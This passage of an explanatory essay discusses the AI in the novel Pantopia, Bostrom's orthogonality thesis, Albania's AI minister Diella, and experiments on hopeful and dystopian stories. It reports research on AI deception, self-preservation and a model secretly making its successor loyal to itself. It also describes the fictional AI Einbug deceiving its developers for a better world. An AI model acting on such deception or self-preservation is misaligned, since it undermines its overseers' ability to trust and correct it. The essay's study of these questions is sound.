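All of this depends on Einbug having good values. Bescansa asks what would have happened if it had followed Machiavelli instead of Kant. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a general reason to take this question seriously in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal. An AI could be better than any human at science and planning and use those abilities only to make as many paperclips as possible. Learning more about the world would make it better at producing paperclips, but would not give it a reason to change its goal.

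Bostrom also argued that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to continue existing, because it can hardly achieve the goal otherwise. Einbug's first argument begins with this wish to survive, so that part of the novel is quite realistic. The step from survival to human welfare is much weaker. Einbug needs its engineers and the industries that supply them, but that doesn't give it a reason to guarantee a dignified life to billions of other people.

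The second argument has to cover the rest, and a Kantian would defend it by rejecting Bostrom's picture of reason. For the Kantian, reasoning also includes asking whether a goal is worth pursuing. If an agent claims that its goals matter because it is rational, it has to accept the same claim from every other rational being or contradict itself. So the paperclip maker, though clever, would not be fully rational.

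Bostrom can accept this conclusion. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and he allows that a machine could have that skill without being fully rational. Such a machine would be just as dangerous even if a Kantian could fault its reasoning. Kant himself thought that people can know the moral law and still break it. Einbug, for example, knows Kant's ethics thoroughly and still uses Patricia's love affair to start a revolution.

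Burdziej points out that Einbug learned everything from human data, which suggests another possible source for its values. An AI that has absorbed human ideas of justice may be more likely to care about them than one designed from scratch. But the same data also contains human prejudices and Machiavelli's advice on how to hold power.

### Albania's AI minister

On 11 September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI called Diella as minister of state for artificial intelligence. According to EUISS (2025), the European Union's institute for security studies, Diella was to oversee public procurement, the contracts through which the state buys goods and services. *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (Tirana Times, 2025) reported that Rama promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", because an AI cannot take bribes or give in to threats.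 Hannig's republic rests on a similar hope, since Einbug has no relatives to favour and no use for luxuries.

A week later, the avatar, Diella, argued in parliament that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini, 2025, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*). Einbug makes much the same argument when it claims human rights as a rational being. But Einbug worked out its own case, while Diella had begun only that January as a government chatbot.

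The avatar's face and voice soon led to a lawsuit. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reported that the actor Anila Bisha says she never agreed to their use for a virtual minister. The government denies any misuse. In November 2026, the Constitutional Court rejected a challenge by 39 opposition deputies to two provisions of the presidential decrees on Diella. In the court's view, the provisions do not create a new ministry, according to *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (Koha Jonë, 2026).

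The most serious problem is that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes. According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), prosecutors had charged the agency's director and deputy director by August 2026, but had not yet indicted anyone. The suspect tenders do not include the one for Diella's development, so the case does not show that the system itself is corrupt. But it does show the limit of Rama's argument, because even though Diella cannot take bribes, the officials it depends on can.

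Rama told a peace forum in Paris that he still wants AI to handle public procurement entirely, as 24 Orë's *IA do të jetë ndryshim loje”, Rama nga Parisi* reported. The government says auditors will be able to check Diella's decisions, but by August 2026 it had not fully explained how the system would oversee tenders. A company that loses a contract in Albania therefore cannot yet tell what part Diella might play in that decision, while in Pantopia any member could look it up.

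## Do hopeful stories about AI do more good than warnings?

The scheme of paired hopes and fears that Schmeink applied to Hannig's novels comes from a 2019 study by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works about AI and found four main pairs. People hope AI will let them live much longer, but fear losing their humanity in the process. They hope for a life without work, but fear becoming superfluous. They hope machines will satisfy their desires, but fear that people will then stop needing each other. They hope AI will give them power over others, but fear it will turn against them. Cave and Dihal thought people see the outcome as hopeful or frightening depending on whether they believe they are in control.

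A hopeful story and a warning can therefore be about the same invention, as *Pantopia* and *Die Optimierer* are.

The science fiction expert Isabella Hermann reports in *Zukunft ohne Angst* ("Future Without Fear", 2025) that mentions of "Dystopie" in German newspapers rose from four to over 500 in 25 years. The adjective "dystopisch" appeared once in 1998 and more than 700 times in 2023. But "Utopie" is still far more common, and peaked at 3,816 mentions in 2000.

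These counts are weak evidence for or against Hannig's guess that most science fiction is dystopian. Hermann points out that Germans who call a proposal "utopian" usually mean that it is unrealistic. Journalists also use "dystopian" to describe the present. In July 2023, taz applied it to heat records and the poll ratings of the far-right party AfD, in an article that mentioned no novel or film.

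### The case for warnings

Hermann quotes a plea by Hannig that begins "Yes, please, write utopias!" Hannig argues that people who constantly tell themselves how bad everything will get have no chance to think of anything new. She adds that many stories produce many ideas, which lead to more. Researchers can test this psychological claim.

The media scholar Josefine Honke views gloomy stories more favourably. After a school pupil asked her in a live chat why films about AI mostly show dystopian futures, she gave an interview titled *Dystopien tragen einen Moment von Hoffnung und Positivität in sich* ("Dystopias carry a moment of hope and positivity within them"). One could defend this view by arguing that it is pointless to warn people about something they cannot prevent. Hannig's own chronicle of the Bundesrepublik Europa, for example, lists one by one the laws that led to the state of 2052,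 and citizens could have stopped any of them.

Some dystopias have helped people protest. Women in many countries have worn the robes from Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* to demonstrate against restrictions on abortion. Hermann also cites a British survey of people who had just seen *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 film about a climate disaster. They were more worried about climate change than before and more willing to do something about it, at least for a while. One simple explanation, from *Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics*, is that a dystopia shows people a condition they will work to avoid.

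The critics Hermann cites think the many current dystopias have the opposite effect. Frightening people about the environment can make them defensive and passive. The historian Jill Lepore wrote in 2017 that the only advice in recent dystopian fiction is to "despair more". Others suspect that readers finish such a book relieved that their own world is not so bad yet, and then do nothing.

### Experiments with The Hunger Games

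*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) tested some of these claims in three experiments with 272 American adults and 701 students. In each experiment, one group read an excerpt from *The Hunger Games*, in which a girl rises up against a cruel government, and then watched about 17 minutes of scenes from the films. A control group read and watched nothing. Everyone then rated how justified various actions are against a government that people perceive as unjust, from 0 ("never") to 100 ("always").

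The table gives the average ratings from all three experiments together.

| Action | *The Hunger Games* | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 73 | 74 |
| Property damage | 34 | 28 |
| Cyberattacks | 34 | 30 |
| Violent protest | 27 | 21 |
| Armed rebellion | 27 | 20 |

The story made people more tolerant of violence but left their view of peaceful disobedience unchanged. *Divergent*, another dystopian series, had a similar effect on attitudes to violence in the first experiment. In the second experiment, one group watched car crashes and fistfights from *The Fast and the Furious*. As Jones and Paris explain on the political science site Good Authority, these scenes did not significantly increase support for violence, so violent images alone probably do not explain the result.

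In the third experiment, one group read and watched real news about violent protests in Thailand. People who saw *The Hunger Games* rated violent protest at 30, compared with 23 in the news group. However, the control group rated it at 25, and the gap between the *Hunger Games* and control groups was small enough to be chance.

The experiments are also relevant to Hannig's "eternal anyway", the feeling that one cannot change anything. Political scientists call the opposite belief *efficacy*. Jones and Paris measured it in the third experiment and found no drop after *The Hunger Games*. Trust in politicians did not fall in any of the three experiments, and neither did people's plans to sign petitions or contact their representative.

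This is fairly good evidence that one dystopia does not make people apathetic. But Hannig objects to hearing such stories all the time, and half an hour in an experiment cannot reproduce that. The choice of story also matters. Katniss fights back, while Samson, in *Die Optimierer*, ends up on a chip in a new robot. Readers of that novel have to work out for themselves what resistance would look like, unless Hannig is in the classroom to help them.

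It is also unclear whether the effect is good. Tolerance for armed rebellion may be useful under a dictatorship, but many people in democracies also think their government is unjust. Hannig imagined where that can lead in *Parts Per Million*. Jones and Paris themselves think it highly unlikely that a dystopia alone would lead people to political violence, which also depends on grievances, resources and opportunity.

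None of these stories is mainly about AI. The closest evidence Jones and Paris mention comes from the political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, who studied science fiction about "killer robots". Such stories do not affect the general public's attitudes to autonomous weapons, but they seem to influence people who consume a lot of science fiction. Hannig's regular readers may well belong to that group.

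### Experiments with utopias

Hopeful stories also have risks. The sociologist Ruth Levitas wrote that utopias can move people to change their society, give them a standard for criticising it, or compensate them for its faults by letting them escape into a daydream. Daniel and Wendt (2025), in *Die Utopie lebt!*, add that utopias can make existing power look legitimate and so help preserve it. This risk is easy to see with AI, because companies that sell it benefit when people picture a future in which AI products have solved their problems.

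Julian Fernando and colleagues tested Levitas's three functions in *Functions of Utopia* (2018). In one experiment with 201 Americans, participants who wrote a description of their own ideal society were then more willing than a control group to work for change, for example by volunteering or donating money. They scored 4.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.34 for the control group, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. They were also less satisfied with their present society, at 2.61 compared with 3.18, and had no greater wish to escape into fantasy.

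These results support Hannig, since imagining something better made people more critical and more willing to act. A set of surveys for the same article gave less clear results. People who liked to think about ideal societies were keener on change, but also on daydreaming.

Another experiment, with 197 people, tested whether the order of ideas matters. Participants who described an ideal society first and the present one second became more willing to act. Those who described them in the reverse order were no more willing than the control groups. *Pantopia* follows the first order, starting with Einbug's view of the finished republic and then going back to Patricia and Henry's time. But a novel moves between the two many times, so the experiment doesn't show how Hannig should have arranged hers.

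A more basic difference between these experiments and reading a novel is that the participants invented their own utopias, so they presumably liked them. Hannig also invents her own when she writes, but her readers get someone else's ideal society and may dislike it.

In *Greens or space invaders*, Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues came closer to the reader's situation by asking people to imagine a utopia. In two experiments, with 124 and 288 participants, one group read about an ecological city with clean energy, protected habitats and just enough for everyone. Another read about a rich city where people live alongside "advanced computers, robots and appliances" that meet almost every need. Participants then wrote a few sentences about life in the city they had read about.

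In the first experiment, both cities were about equally popular. The more people liked the green city, the more they wanted to change society, and the more likely they were to donate part of a $1 bonus to an environmental group. Liking the high-tech city had no such effect. People thought life there would be less warm and friendly than their ordinary lives.

The second experiment suggested a reason. Participants were more inclined to think that ordinary people could help bring about the green city. Fernando and colleagues suggest that many people expect advanced technology to arrive if things continue as they are, and leave its development to experts. This is an optimistic version of the "eternal anyway", in which people believe the good future is coming anyway and they don't have to work for it.

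The comparison was somewhat unfair to the high-tech city, because the second experiment measured intentions such as signing a petition to protect the environment, which a story about clean energy encourages. Nobody asked participants whether they would support a law on AI or join a campaign against surveillance. Still, the result is a problem for hopeful stories about AI in particular, because the robots in them tend to do the work that readers might otherwise do themselves.

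*Pantopia* has features of both cities. Its world price protects nature, and any member can propose a law, so ordinary people have plenty to do once the republic exists. But Einbug planned the revolution and says in the prologue that a non-human intelligence was necessary, a claim Burdziej found dystopian. A reader who believes it may decide to wait for an AI like Einbug rather than act.

All these experiments measured attitudes or small donations within minutes. A novel takes many hours to read, and people mostly choose novels they expect to like. A novel's effect could be stronger because readers spend longer with the characters, or weaker because *Pantopia* attracts people who already want a fairer world.

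### Hermann's middle position

Hermann shares Hannig's worry about despair but distrusts utopias. In *Zukunft ohne Angst* she argues that an elite often wants to impose its own utopia, and that this becomes totalitarian when it ignores individuals. She also argues that every utopia excludes those who cannot or do not want to belong. She thinks even *Brave New World* and *1984* are basically utopias for the people in power, and look dystopian only to those who do not fit in. Samson's story in *Die Optimierer* supports her argument.

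Thomas More's original island has the same problem. Wiedergrün, Unterhuber and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fantastikforschung als Hoffnungsforschung* that its happiness depends on forced labour, slavery and surveillance. They suggest that More's Utopia was still dystopian, though much less so than the England of his day.

Hermann recommends what she calls the *anti-dystopia*. Anti-dystopian stories begin amid real catastrophes but do not treat them as the end. Hermann writes in *Das Konzept der Anti-Dystopie als Narrativ für die Zukunft* that the future in these stories will be chaotic and full of contradictions "but not necessarily bad". Her main example is Kim Stanley Robinson's *The Ministry for the Future* (2020), a novel about fighting climate change.

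This is close to what Hannig likes about solarpunk, so she and Hermann disagree less about stories in general than Hannig's call for utopias suggests. Hermann's objections apply more to *Pantopia* and its single world republic.

In 2026, Hermann had to put her doubts aside for a workshop on the future of AI at SCRIPTS, a research cluster in Berlin. Three groups of five people each developed a scenario for the next ten years, one dystopian, one utopian and one ambivalent. Hermann guided the utopian group, as she describes in *On the Possibility of Imagining Utopias* (2026). In earlier workshops, she had found that positive visions were often clichés about flying cars or relied on the belief that well-informed people automatically make the right decisions. Einbug comes close to that belief when it blames bad behaviour on a lack of resources and information.

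The group first collected uses of AI they would welcome, such as fairer healthcare and assistants that help citizens deal with public offices. They then sketched a day in the life of Kai, a teenager in a society where AI stays mostly in the background and people have time for each other and for politics. Everyone was enthusiastic. One participant said that he had never thought so positively about the future, and that people can make real whatever they can imagine.

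His reasoning would also apply to dystopias, and the evidence is weak. Hermann led the group herself, measured nothing and does not report how the other two groups felt afterwards. But the scenario is more useful than the clichés she had feared, partly because the people who wrote it had paid attention to warnings. They wanted a law against business models whose algorithms divide society, which would be unlikely to occur to someone who had heard only good news about technology.

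### Stories as training data

Stories about AI may also affect AI itself. A large language model learns by predicting text in an enormous collection of writing, which includes novels about murderous computers and research on how AI might deceive people. When someone tells the model that it is an AI assistant, it may behave as AIs do in those texts. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend. Hannig's argument concerned human readers, but this possibility is another reason to want hopeful stories.

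*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested it by training four versions of a fairly small language model from scratch. The first version got ordinary web text. The second got the same text with most writing about AI filtered out, including passages about evil machines such as HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The other two got the ordinary text plus about one percent artificial documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in the third version's documents and well in the fourth's.

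The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not like those in the second.

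| Training text | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones. They worked even in situations the documents had not covered, where the extra bad examples made no difference. But the ordinary text already contained plenty of *AI risk narratives* (stories and other accounts of how AI could harm people or escape their control), so a few more may not have added much.

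Developers normally train a model further to make it helpful and safe before releasing it. When Tice and colleagues did this and told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read extra good examples still chose the bad action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Even the model that had read extra bad examples did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later.

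The experiment gives novelists little reason to stop writing warnings. The filter removed news, research and fiction together, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from removing the fiction. Adding good examples also worked far better than filtering. Many of these examples described an AI that considers doing something harmful, explains why it should not, and chooses the better action, so they were not simply cheerful stories.

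The study also doesn't show that the world needs more books like *Pantopia* to make AI safe. The researchers used other AI models to write almost 15 million documents, including news articles, textbook chapters, film plots and science fiction. One more novel would make little difference among so many, and a developer can produce the texts without asking any author. In some of the experiments, though, the researchers also used some of the several hundred thousand stories about well-behaved AIs that a team called Hyperstition had put together for them.

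Einbug would also be a poor example for a model to learn from, because it deceives its developers to bring about a better world. A developer would have to decide whether such deception counts as good behaviour before adding the novel to the training text.

The results may not carry over to the strongest current models, which are far larger and go through much more training after this stage. Choosing between two answers is also much easier than behaving well during a long task. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as unsafe computer code, can make it behave badly in many other situations, and Tice and colleagues found that the good stories did not prevent this.
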